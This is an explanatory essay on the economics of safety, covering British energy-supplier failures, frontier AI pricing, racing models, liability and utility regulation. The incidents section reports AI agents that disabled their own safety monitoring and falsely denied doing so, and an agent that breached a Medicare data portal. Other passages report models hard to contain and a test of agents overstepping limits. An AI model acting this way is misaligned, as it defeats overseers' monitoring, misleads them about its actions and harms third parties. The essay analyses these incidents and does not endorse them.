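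Much of that money would have gone to plants that already existed, and new ones take years to build, so a higher price might have added little capacity by 2027. But companies deciding whether to build must now consider that governments may limit prices again when capacity is scarce. In January 2026, PJM's board decided to seek a two-auction extension of the limits. By mid-2026, PJM's chief executive was asking whether the market's basic assumptions still held, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Gridlocked* (2026), which argues for more public ownership of the grid.

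Other designs pay generators through contracts for energy. Under a reliability option, a generator receives a regular payment and in return pays customers the difference whenever the market price rises above a set level. McRae and Wolak found in *Reliability Options in Renewables-Dominated Electricity Markets* that this design weakened incentives in Colombia. Large generators could influence when the options took effect. Hydroelectric companies also had a reason to sell more electricity in advance and store less water, which made shortages more likely.

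Wolak would instead require a market-wide system of standard contracts, in which generators sell energy years ahead at a fixed price. A generator that had promised a megawatt-hour for $50 and couldn't produce it would have to buy a replacement at the market price, perhaps $5,000. The risk would give it a strong reason to keep its plant working or arrange a backup, but only if it has enough money to cover the loss.

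### British suppliers that could not cover their losses

British energy suppliers also make promises about future prices. A household may fix its price for a year or pay a default tariff limited by Ofgem's price cap. The supplier can buy the energy in advance (hedging) or wait and hope that wholesale prices fall.

Suppose a supplier has 100,000 households and would break even by buying all their energy in advance. If it waits, wholesale costs are equally likely to rise or fall by £100 per household, so the supplier would gain or lose £10 million. But if its owners have invested only £20 per household, they can lose no more than £2 million. Waiting gains them £4 million on average, and other people bear the rest of any loss. Shavell described the same problem for companies that can cause more harm than they can pay for.

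Britain had made it easy to become a supplier, and dozens of companies entered the market in the 2010s. Many had little capital and competed by offering low prices. Until 2019, Ofgem licensed suppliers without testing their finances. Even a careful supplier had a reason not to hedge fully, because if wholesale prices fell, its customers could switch to a cheaper rival and leave it with expensive energy it no longer needed.

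Wholesale gas prices rose steeply in the second half of 2021, but Ofgem reset the price cap only every six months at the time. The cap from October 2021, £1,277 a year for a typical household, was based on earlier, much lower wholesale prices. Suppliers that had not hedged had to buy energy for more than they could charge for it. Nearly 30 suppliers, with about 4 million household customers, failed between July 2021 and May 2022.

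None of these households lost power, because the generators and network companies kept working. Ofgem moved most of them to other suppliers, which then had to buy extra energy at the new prices. Ofgem let those suppliers recover the cost from all customers, including those who had never chosen a risky company. The National Audit Office, which reviews public spending, put the cost at £2.7 billion, or about £94 per household.

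That figure leaves out Bulb, the largest supplier to fail, with about 1.6 million customers. The government considered Bulb too large to hand to a rival in the usual way, so it paid to keep the company running until Octopus Energy took over in December 2022.

The price cap caused suppliers to lose money when wholesale prices rose, but they could have largely protected themselves by buying energy on the same schedule as the cap's formula. Oxera, a consultancy that reviewed the supplier failures for Ofgem, concluded in 2022 that Ofgem had let suppliers enter the market and grow with too little of their own money at stake.

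Ofgem has since changed both sets of rules. It began resetting the cap every three months in October 2022. Since March 2025, it has also set suppliers a target of £115 in capital for each household that buys both gas and electricity. With that much capital, the owners in the example would bear the whole £10 million loss if prices rose, so they would no longer gain on average by waiting. But a new company needs £11.5 million in capital to serve 100,000 such homes, which makes it harder for small suppliers to challenge the large ones.

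## What do competing AI providers gain or lose by spending on safety?

Frontier AI providers develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. Like airlines, they set their own prices and pay for safety out of revenue that rivals can take from them. But providers in the United States, unlike airlines, largely decide for themselves how safe their product needs to be. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, which the advocacy group ARI published in August 2026, no American law requires a developer's safety practices to match the risks of its models.

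### What providers compete on

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The table shows standard prices in early December 2026, as listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The last column gives the cost of a task that uses 200,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens.

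| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8 | $40 | $3.60 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8 | $40 | $3.60 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | $4 | $20 | $1.80 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | $2 | $10 | $0.90 |

Anthropic and OpenAI both charged $10 and $50 for their previous best models, and a fifth less for the new ones they released in November. Google charged half its present price until the end of that month.

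Models with the same token price can cost very different amounts to use. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same token prices. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, gave them equal scores but found that Astra cost about 40% as much per task as Fable. On coding tasks it cost about 60% as much, mainly because it used fewer tokens. OpenAI advertised Astra as doing more useful work per dollar.

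Prices fall fastest for models that are no longer the best. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models, but show no steady decline for top models. The paper sorts models partly by price, so a top model whose price fell could move into a lower group, which would hide some of the decline at the top. An older analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test.

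A provider can charge a high price for a new ability only until a rival matches it. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, an early model trained to reason at length. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek began offering a reasoning model at $0.55 per million input tokens.

Customers also pay for speed. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at up to 54 tokens a second, so a 2,700-token answer took at least 50 seconds. Anthropic charges double for a mode that runs Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI charges three times the standard price for its fastest service and will raise that to six times the standard price in March 2027.

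AI providers release new models every few months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 in November. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, and replaced it about ten weeks later. In the earlier example of two companies about to launch, safer testing took three months. A frontier provider that waited that long could miss an entire generation of models.

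The financial incentive to provide reliable service is weaker. Google generally charges only for requests that succeed, so it loses revenue during an outage. Since November, however, it has charged for the usable part of a very long answer even if the request then times out. A customer can also lose much more than Google does. If a five-cent request fails and the customer loses a $100 order as a result, Google loses only five cents.

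Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, when the US government used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the withdrawal to June 12 and the return to July 1. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year, so it would take about 52 years to accumulate those 19 days of downtime. As with nuclear plants, an AI provider may lose more from an official shutdown than from ordinary faults, which gives it a reason to do whatever safety work would prevent one.

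OpenAI's finances show how much a provider can lose by falling behind. Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). At that rate, a safeguard that drove away 1% of customers' spending would cost $500 million a year. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that the company's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year, so a $1 billion training run would cost about $12 billion two years later. A company in this position needs investors to pay for the next model, and they may hesitate if a rival is ahead.

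### Safety that business customers can see

Customers notice a safeguard when it gets in the way of their work. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it set the model to pass certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a less capable one, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker model, even though Fable cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models.

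Even an accurate filter can block many harmless requests. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of the dangerous ones but also flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it catches 99 dangerous ones and wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless ones. Reducing the share of harmless requests flagged to 0.1% would give customers about 9,000 more good answers, so competition rewards a provider for doing it. Catching 99.9% of dangerous requests instead of 99% would better protect the public but win no customers. The provider can also please customers for less money by loosening the filter, which lets more dangerous requests through.

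Anthropic says it later changed Fable 5's biology safeguards to produce far fewer false alarms. It released Fable 5.1 with further changes to its safety measures and new privacy protection for businesses. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that such launches might become the norm, since greater intelligence alone was no longer enough.

Privacy and safety can conflict. Anthropic normally keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse, but some businesses don't want a supplier to keep any. Anthropic is building a system that will monitor data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without data retention and add the monitoring later. Anthropic evidently values their business enough to accept a gap in a safeguard that mainly protects people other than the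 customer.

Safety work can bring in revenue when checking who customers are lets a provider sell abilities that it would otherwise have to block. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber through a trusted-access programme for $20 and $100 per million tokens, twice the price of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also lets security teams and life scientists apply for looser safeguards.

Some businesses also pay for control over where their data goes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge 10% more to process requests in a particular region, at least on their newer models. OpenAI adds the same 10% for service that meets the requirements of the US government's security programme for cloud software.

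OpenAI presents good behaviour as a reason to buy its models. It describes GPT-6 Astra as its best-aligned model, meaning the one that best follows users' intentions, and tells customers they can delegate work to it with more confidence. Its evidence is a test based on an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test measures whether a model oversteps its limits when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, did so in 48% of cases with its usual safeguards off, and Astra never did. A perfect score on one test is limited evidence, because even a model that passed 100 trials could fail up to about 3% of the time, and it might behave worse in situations unlike the test.

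Providers evidently expect safety and reliability to win business customers, but a price list doesn't show how many customers buy these services. Most of the features also protect the buyer. A company has much more reason to pay for an agent that won't delete its files than for one that won't help a stranger attack someone else.

### A race to be first

The best-known model of safety in AI competition is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In the model, several teams race to build a transformative AI system, and the first to succeed wins everything. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance that the winner's system avoids disaster equals the winner's s.

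A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team values a rival's safe success the same as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all n teams choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth e × s more to it than losing, so it gains εes/μ. But when it wins, which happens with a chance of 1/n, its system is less safe, and this costs it ε/n on average. The two balance when

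s = μ ÷ (n × e)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Twice as many teams therefore means half as much safety.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can set its safety level as high as its lead over the second team divided by e. Above that level, the second team would do better by cutting its own safety to win. These formulas give the following risks of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1.

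| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 4 | 50% | 61% |
| 8 | 75% | 78% |

More competitors and more information each make the race more dangerous in both columns. If capability varies more between competitors, the leader is usually further ahead and can be safer without losing its lead.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, revised the model so that a small lead makes a team more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. In this version, races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more. Learning how close the race is can ease the pressure on teams that are far apart, but it gives teams that are close a reason to cut safety. Frontier providers constantly get this information from public test results, which showed the top two companies level in September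 2026.

The market for AI models is less extreme than either race, because the company that comes second this month can still sell its model and may lead next month. If it delays a release, it loses customers but not its whole business. The comparison to a race fits better if a provider believes that one AI model will soon give its owner a lasting advantage, for example by speeding up the development of later models.

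### When customers bear the cost of accidents

Many buyers of AI models build them into their own products and have to answer for what goes wrong. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the loss and the provider bears none. The companies make their decisions in this order:

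1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee.
3. Each firm decides how much more safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms compete by choosing how much to sell.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b is the extra cost of accidents before anyone adds safety training. The provider trains on n examples and the firm on k. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because the provider's general examples are less useful to a firm than examples from its own business. β measures how quickly more training reduces accidents.

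The firm adds examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. Let L be the yearly profit the firm would lose to accidents with no extra training, and let λ be the cost of one of its examples. It aims for a total, k + n^ρ, of

(β × L ÷ λ)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

If L is $1 million, λ is $100 and β is 1, the firm aims for the equivalent of 100 of its own examples. If the provider's training is worth 25 of those, the firm adds the other 75.

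The provider's training helps every firm, but the provider can't collect the full benefit. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the provider has ten customers, keeps half of the gain in each negotiation and pays $10 per example. The table compares the provider's choice with the one that would maximize the whole industry's profit.

| | Provider's own choice | Best for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's examples | 625 | 2,500 |
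| Provider's cost | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| Examples each firm adds | 75 | 50 |
| Cost to the ten firms | $75,000 | $50,000 |
| Total cost | $81,250 | $75,000 |

Going from 625 examples to 2,500 would cost the provider $18,750 and save its customers $25,000. The provider would get back only half of that saving, $12,500, so it stops at 625. The customers would be willing to pay for more examples together, but each one bargains alone.

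In this example, the provider's underinvestment wastes money but doesn't make the products less safe, because the firms add whatever training is missing. Underinvestment lowers safety only when the provider's training exceeds what the firms would choose, and they therefore add none.

These figures assume that each firm pays a fixed subscription. If the firms pay by the token, as most buyers of frontier models do, each additional sale costs them more and they lose customers to rivals. They then can't pay the provider as much, so the provider does less safety training.

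Competition both strengthens and weakens a firm's incentive to invest in safety. A travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes customers from other agencies. The agency gains from these customers, but the industry as a whole gains little when they switch. Suppose the ten firms' products have a similarity of 0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1. Each firm then aims for a total of 100 examples, while a total of 38 would maximise the industry's profit. But with more competitors, each firm sells less, so it saves less by reducing its cost per unit. If the same market had only two firms, each would aim for a total of 160.

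The choice that is best for the industry leaves out harm the firms don't pay for, so the extra training that competition produces may still be well worth its cost to society.

Tsoy also examines what a regulator can do. In the example, each measure below would change a firm's total safety training as follows.

| Measure | Total per firm, compared with 100 |
|---|---|
| Minimum of 80 for each firm's product | 100 |
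| Minimum of 150 for each firm's product | 150 |
| Minimum of 2,500 examples for the provider | 100 |
| Fines that make accidents four times as costly to firms | 200 |
| Subsidy for half of the firms' training costs | 141 |
| Subsidy for half of the provider's training costs | 100 |

Setting a safety minimum for the provider or subsidizing it doesn't raise total safety in this case, because the firms that use its model respond by doing less themselves. Both policies do make the same level of safety cheaper to reach. Minimums and fines can reduce profits so much that firms stop using the model or the provider leaves the market. Subsidies avoid this problem but cost public money.

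In the model, making the provider share the firms' existing liability changes nothing, because the provider raises its fees to match. New liability can raise safety spending, but it also lowers everyone's profits, which reduces what they gain from safety.

The main version of the model has only one provider. Tsoy argues that adding others would lower fees without changing safety spending, as long as customers can't switch freely. That is doubtful when providers split the customers. A provider that serves five firms instead of ten gets half the return from the same training, so the formula implies that it would do less of it.

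The model is also based on the assumptions that a regulator can enforce its rules perfectly and that safety training never makes an AI model less useful, although Fable 5's safeguards show that safety measures can. Most importantly, it covers only frequent, minor errors that more training steadily reduces, not catastrophes. A firm can learn how much bad advice costs it, but no travel agency would pay for its AI supplier to make a model less useful to someone building a weapon.

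### When a weak minimum lowers safety

A minimum standard never makes products less safe in Tsoy's model, but *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which it can. An AI provider and a specialist company that adapts the provider's AI first agree how to divide the revenue. The provider then raises the AI's safety to some level, and the specialist raises it further. Revenue is proportional to the final level of safety, and each company's cost is proportional to the square of the safety it adds.

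Suppose two companies split revenue equally, revenue equals the level of safety, and each company's cost equals the square of its contribution to safety. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25, so safety reaches 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and makes a profit of 0.1875.

A regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49. If the provider does no safety work, the specialist has to supply the full 0.49. It earns 0.245 and pays 0.240, so it barely stays in business. The provider's profit rises to 0.245 because it has no costs. The rule shifts all the safety work to the specialist and reduces safety from 0.5 to 0.49. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by almost a quarter.

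Minimum safety standards for both companies can prevent this. If the provider's model has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist's product a level of 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The two companies would like to agree on these levels without a regulator, but once the provider had done its part, the specialist would earn more by doing less than it had promised.

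Tsoy attributes the different results to the quadratic costs and to how Laufer and colleagues treat bargaining and competition. Without regulation, the specialist in Laufer and colleagues' model adds the same 0.25 whatever the provider does. If the provider cuts back, the product becomes less safe and the provider loses revenue. The minimum protects the provider from that loss by forcing the specialist to make up the shortfall. In Tsoy's model, the firms already make up the shortfall by choice, so a minimum below their target has no effect.

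A provider's gain from safety work also depends on when it negotiates its payment. In Tsoy's model, the provider bargains over its fee after doing the work, so it earns less if it has done less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on their shares of the revenue before the work is done.

Which model is more realistic depends partly on how easily customers can make up for safety work that a provider skips. OpenAI no longer lets new customers fine-tune its AI models (train them further on the customer's own examples). Those customers can still filter a model's answers or have staff check them, but they can't correct the model itself. A rule that applies only to customers may therefore cover nobody who can fix dangers built into the model.

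### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

Providers have said openly that competition affects how much safety they will promise. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes how Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that it made little sense to commit itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Thomas, OpenAI responded to the same pressure by spending less time on safety tests before releases.

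Some companies' safety policies depend partly on what their competitors do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of the same year warned that the company's adoption of the measures it described might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

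These policies fit the earlier example of two companies that would both gain from more testing but would each lose by testing alone. A promise to match rivals could help if each company also raised its standards when the others did. But OpenAI's clause is about relaxing requirements, so a careless company could lead a more careful one to weaken its safeguards.

A company that blames its rivals when it weakens a safety commitment may also have other reasons. The commitment might have proved technically difficult, or the company might want the revenue, so its explanation can't establish what it would have done without competition. ARI says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its safety commitments or found a way around them within two years, and stresses that no outside standard stopped them. Without such a standard, a provider with no rivals could have done the same.

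### Incidents and the market's reaction

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had publicly described 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running software or using websites. In two cases described on October 20, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

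In June, one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the government didn't find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This harm to a bystander was an externality, so customers happy with their own agents had no direct reason to leave OpenAI over it.

It is hard to tell whether customers or investors punished OpenAI for the incidents. Fortune reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue hardly changed between the end of September and the end of November, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Some customers may have left because of the incidents. But Anthropic and Google were competing hard on price and ability in those months, and competition from either would have slowed OpenAI's growth even without the incidents.

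The timing of the disclosures makes the effect even harder to measure. Economists could compare an airline's share price before and after a crash because everyone heard about it at once, but OpenAI published its cases in batches, months after most of them happened. A provider can also choose how much to disclose, so a strong reaction from customers might lead it to report less. The British nuclear site that paid bonuses for low incident counts gave its staff the same incentive to report less.

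The riskiest models may not have reached customers. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported on November 24 that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found those models hard to contain or control in tests. Some staff thought they could fix the problems, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

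These insider accounts don't show how the companies will act when a rival releases something better, but they suggest that safety work can sometimes pay for itself even without a regulator. A company that has spent billions on a model can't sell it while its own staff think it is too dangerous, so work that makes it safe enough to release also brings in revenue. In the meantime, though, the company can benefit from the model by using it to write software and develop the next one. Employees were already debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and in that case no customers can notice what goes wrong.

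## Do frontier AI providers meet the conditions for utility regulation?

Most proposals to regulate AI as a utility are about who can buy access to AI models and on what terms. Few include price control, and few are made mainly for safety reasons.

When Sam Altman compared AI to electricity and water, he was describing a way to sell it in large quantities, and he did not call for a regulator. Dellinger (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*, quotes him predicting at an infrastructure conference that people will buy intelligence "from us on a meter". OpenAI already sells AI this way when it charges by the token. Altman added that if there is too little AI, either the price will rise until only rich people can afford it or society will ration it through central planning, which "almost always" goes badly. His answer, according to Blaze Media's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock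 he wants AI on a meter*, was to "flood the market".

### What advocates propose

The most detailed proposals come from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group that Sitaraman directs. The group divides the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. ChatGPT, for example, is an application that runs on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI trained largely on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centres.

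In *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Sitaraman and Narechania suggest tools for each layer. Chip companies would have to serve customers equally while chips are scarce. Cloud companies would have to stay out of the layers above them, or at least charge everyone the same published prices. Model providers would have to give application developers equal access. The government could also license some models and run its own cloud service alongside private ones.

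*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) includes a draft bill for the model layer. The bill would forbid providers from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers in price, speed, reliability or access. Providers would have to treat their own products, and companies they have invested in, like any other customer. They could still charge more for faster service, and could refuse customers to prevent fraud or security incidents.

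*After the AI Crash* (2026), also from the Vanderbilt group, adds structural separation. Companies that develop AI software could rent computing power but could not own data centres or chip businesses. Alphabet would have to sell Google Cloud, Microsoft would spin off its cloud business, and Nvidia would give up its stakes in AI developers. For models, the paper recommends equal access and interoperability, which makes it easier for customers to use several providers.

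Besanson and Celani (2026) propose a narrower rule in *The Inference Bottleneck*. A provider would have to offer similar customers the same quality of service and be open about how it routes their requests, but only if evidence showed that it was acting as a gatekeeper.

Two proposals come from outside this debate about access. Huber and Buck suggest in Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) that governments could force large AI systems to offer "reasonable rates and access". Bryson's *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?* (2026) proposes that groups of countries regulate AI companies by treaty. The companies would pay for the infrastructure, education and data they use in each place, in return for stable laws and costs.

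| Proposal | Control of model prices | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sitaraman and Narechania | An option, with no method given | Market power, national security and inequality, with safety as one reason for licences |
| Ramzanali and Rajan | None beyond equal treatment | Protecting businesses that build on the models |
| *After the AI Crash* | An option, but not among its recommendations for models | Preventing another financial crash |
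| Jacobin | "Reasonable rates" | Safety and lost livelihoods |
| Bryson | None proposed | Concentrated wealth and power |

Sitaraman wrote in October 2026 that utility regulation never followed a single blueprint, so a government can adopt some of these tools without the others.

Huber and Buck begin with reports that AI models were close to helping novices create biological threats and could deceive their developers. Those are reasons to control what the models can do and who uses them. Requiring a reasonable price doesn't make a model less dangerous, and requiring equal access could let more people use it. Cohen argues more generally that utility regulation deals well with access to infrastructure but addresses only some of the problems of generative AI.

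Narechania and Sitaraman see some indirect benefits for safety. A government could require the few cloud and model companies that everyone depends on to check their users. Competition could also improve quality, since a company that sells the only software for diagnosing a certain cancer has little reason to make it more accurate. But competition would do much less to prevent harm to people who aren't customers.

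### Is one provider cheaper than three?

Training a model is a fixed cost, like building an electricity grid. Suppose training costs $3 billion, and answering requests costs another $4 per million tokens. If customers buy 1,000 trillion tokens a year, a single provider breaks even at $7 per million. Three providers that each train a model and serve a third of the market must charge $13 per million to break even. By the cost test for a natural monopoly, one provider should serve everyone.

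That advantage shrinks as people use AI more. With ten times as many tokens, one provider would need $4.30 and three would need $4.90. But training costs have also been growing quickly, so it isn't clear which effect will be larger.

The cost test also counts all the extra training as waste. A second electricity grid would deliver the same electricity as the first, but a second AI company may produce a model that is better at some tasks, and it gives the first company a reason to improve. A single provider might also charge far more than $7.

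The market is concentrated, but the leading company has changed since 2023. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, of what businesses spend on access to models. OpenAI received half of this spending at the end of 2023. In 2025, Anthropic received 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Opponents of utility regulation argue that a company that can lose its lead this quickly has little power to exploit customers.

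Ramzanali and Rajan reply that the result may be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has monopoly power for the few months before a rival catches up. They add that a short lead could become permanent if AI models learn to improve themselves. Prices in late 2026 don't fit the serial monopoly argument well, because Anthropic and OpenAI both charged less for their new best models than for the ones they replaced. The claim about a permanent lead is a prediction, and a regulator that waited to see whether it came true might act too late.

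Open-weight models are another source of competition. Their developers publish the numerical parameters that determine how the models behave, so any company with enough computing power can run them. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed models. They therefore limit what a provider can charge for older abilities, but not for the newest ones.

Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open models will solve the problem of concentration. Some come with licences that forbid customers from using them to compete with the developer. Open models also run on chips and clouds from the same few companies, which can favour their own models. A large company may also give software away to strengthen its position. For example, Meta benefits when researchers use PyTorch, its free tool for building AI systems, because it can then add their work to its own products more easily.

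Chips and cloud computing are closer to traditional utilities. *After the AI Crash* reports that three companies receive 63% of cloud revenue and cites estimates that Nvidia has up to 95% of the market for AI chips.

### How hard is it to leave a provider?

Many businesses could not operate without another company's AI model. Nine out of ten companies in one 2025 group at Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, had built their business around AI from the start. Nearly all of them depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, according to Ramzanali and Wheeler's *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026).

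The main example of the danger is what happened to Windsurf, which sells a coding tool. In May 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would cut off access to some of its Claude models. Anthropic said it was saving its capacity for lasting partnerships, and one of its founders said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. But Anthropic also had its own coding tool, which competed with Windsurf's.

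Some frustrated customers left Windsurf. Its sale to OpenAI fell through, Google hired its leaders, and another coding company then bought it. Windsurf's customers could later choose among more than 20 models, and the default was based on Claude. Losing a supplier therefore hurt Windsurf but did not destroy it, whereas a coal mine might not survive losing its only railway line. One case can't show how often companies lose a supplier like this, or how many founders avoid a market because they fear it.

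The cost of switching depends on how much work a customer has to repeat. *The Inference Bottleneck* counts a customer as dependent if leaving would require substantial redesign and testing, or would noticeably worsen cost, quality or legal compliance. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a model and a rival offers the same quality for 20% less. If the company has to spend $300,000 on redesign and tests, switching takes 18 months to pay for itself, by which time both models may be out of date. But frequent releases give customers regular chances to leave, because moving to their present provider's next model can also require tests. If those tests cost $200,000, changing providers at that moment costs the company only $100,000 extra, which it recovers in six months.

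Ownership links make the market less competitive than the number of companies suggests. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in OpenAI, while Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in Anthropic. Google also supplies Anthropic and is one of its main rivals. Ramzanali and Rajan also cite an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law. The FTC found that a cloud company had given a large AI partner priority over a start-up for scarce chips.

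Frontier AI providers meet some of the conditions for utility regulation. They supply something that many other businesses need, their fixed costs are high, and they often compete with their own customers. But customers have at least three close alternatives, and the leading company changes. Together, these facts support access rules more than price controls.

### Setting the return on a model that sells for a year

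A regulator that wanted "reasonable rates" could use cost-of-service regulation. Knowledge Problem explains that the allowed return on capital should match what investors could earn elsewhere.

Suppose one company spends $3 billion on grid equipment that lasts 30 years, and another spends $3 billion training a model that sells for one year. The regulator spreads each cost evenly over the life of the asset and allows a 10% return on the asset's average value during the year.

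| Recovered from customers in the first year | Grid equipment | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $100 million | $3,000 million |
| Return | $295 million | $150 million |
| Total | $395 million | $3,150 million |

Most of the grid's bill depends on the rate of return, which commissions have long experience of setting, but almost all of the model's bill depends on how long the model will sell. If the regulator expects it to sell for two years, customers pay $1,725 million in the first year. If a better model then ends its sales, $1.5 billion, half of the training cost, is still to be recovered from customers. Either investors lose that money, or customers of the next model pay for a model they no longer use.

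The regulator also has to forecast sales. If answering requests costs $4 per million tokens and the provider sells 1,000 trillion tokens in the model's one year, it has to charge $7.15 per million to cover that cost and recover the $3,150 million. If a rival takes half of those sales, the price it needs rises to $10.30, which would drive away more customers. An electricity network can raise its price after a fall in sales because most of its customers have no alternative.

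Failed training runs create another problem. Suppose one run in three produces nothing the provider can sell. If the regulator counts only the successful runs, each one has to bring in $4,725 million after serving costs for investors to receive an average of $3,150 million across all runs. The $4,725 million is $1,725 million more than the run cost, a return of 115% on the model's average value. Few regulators would want to defend a return that high in public. If they instead let the provider charge customers for failed runs, the provider would have less reason to avoid failures.

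Even a correct price might come too late. American state commissions examine a utility's documents, hear testimony from its opponents and may have to defend their decision in court, according to Tech Policy Press' *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment*. If that took nine months from the model's launch, the approved price would cover only the last three months of sales. A regulator could set a temporary price and order refunds later, but customers would not know the final price until then.

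A regulator that sets a multi-year price cap does not have to value each model, but it still has to decide what to cap. If it caps token prices, for example, a provider could charge more for the same task by selling a model that writes longer answers.

Advocates of equal access have a good reply to this objection. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that important parts of the AI supply chain are stable enough to regulate even though the technology keeps changing. A regulator can order a provider to treat two customers alike without knowing what its model cost to train or how long it will last. The same reply doesn't support price regulation of models. Price control would be more practical for data-centre buildings and power connections, which last much longer than a model.

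### Equal access still requires decisions about price

Suppose a coding task costs an outside developer $3.60 in tokens at the provider's normal price. The provider spends $1.50 to process the same task and sells its own coding tool for $3 per task. An outside developer who matches that price loses 60 cents on every task, even though the provider charges all outside developers the same price.

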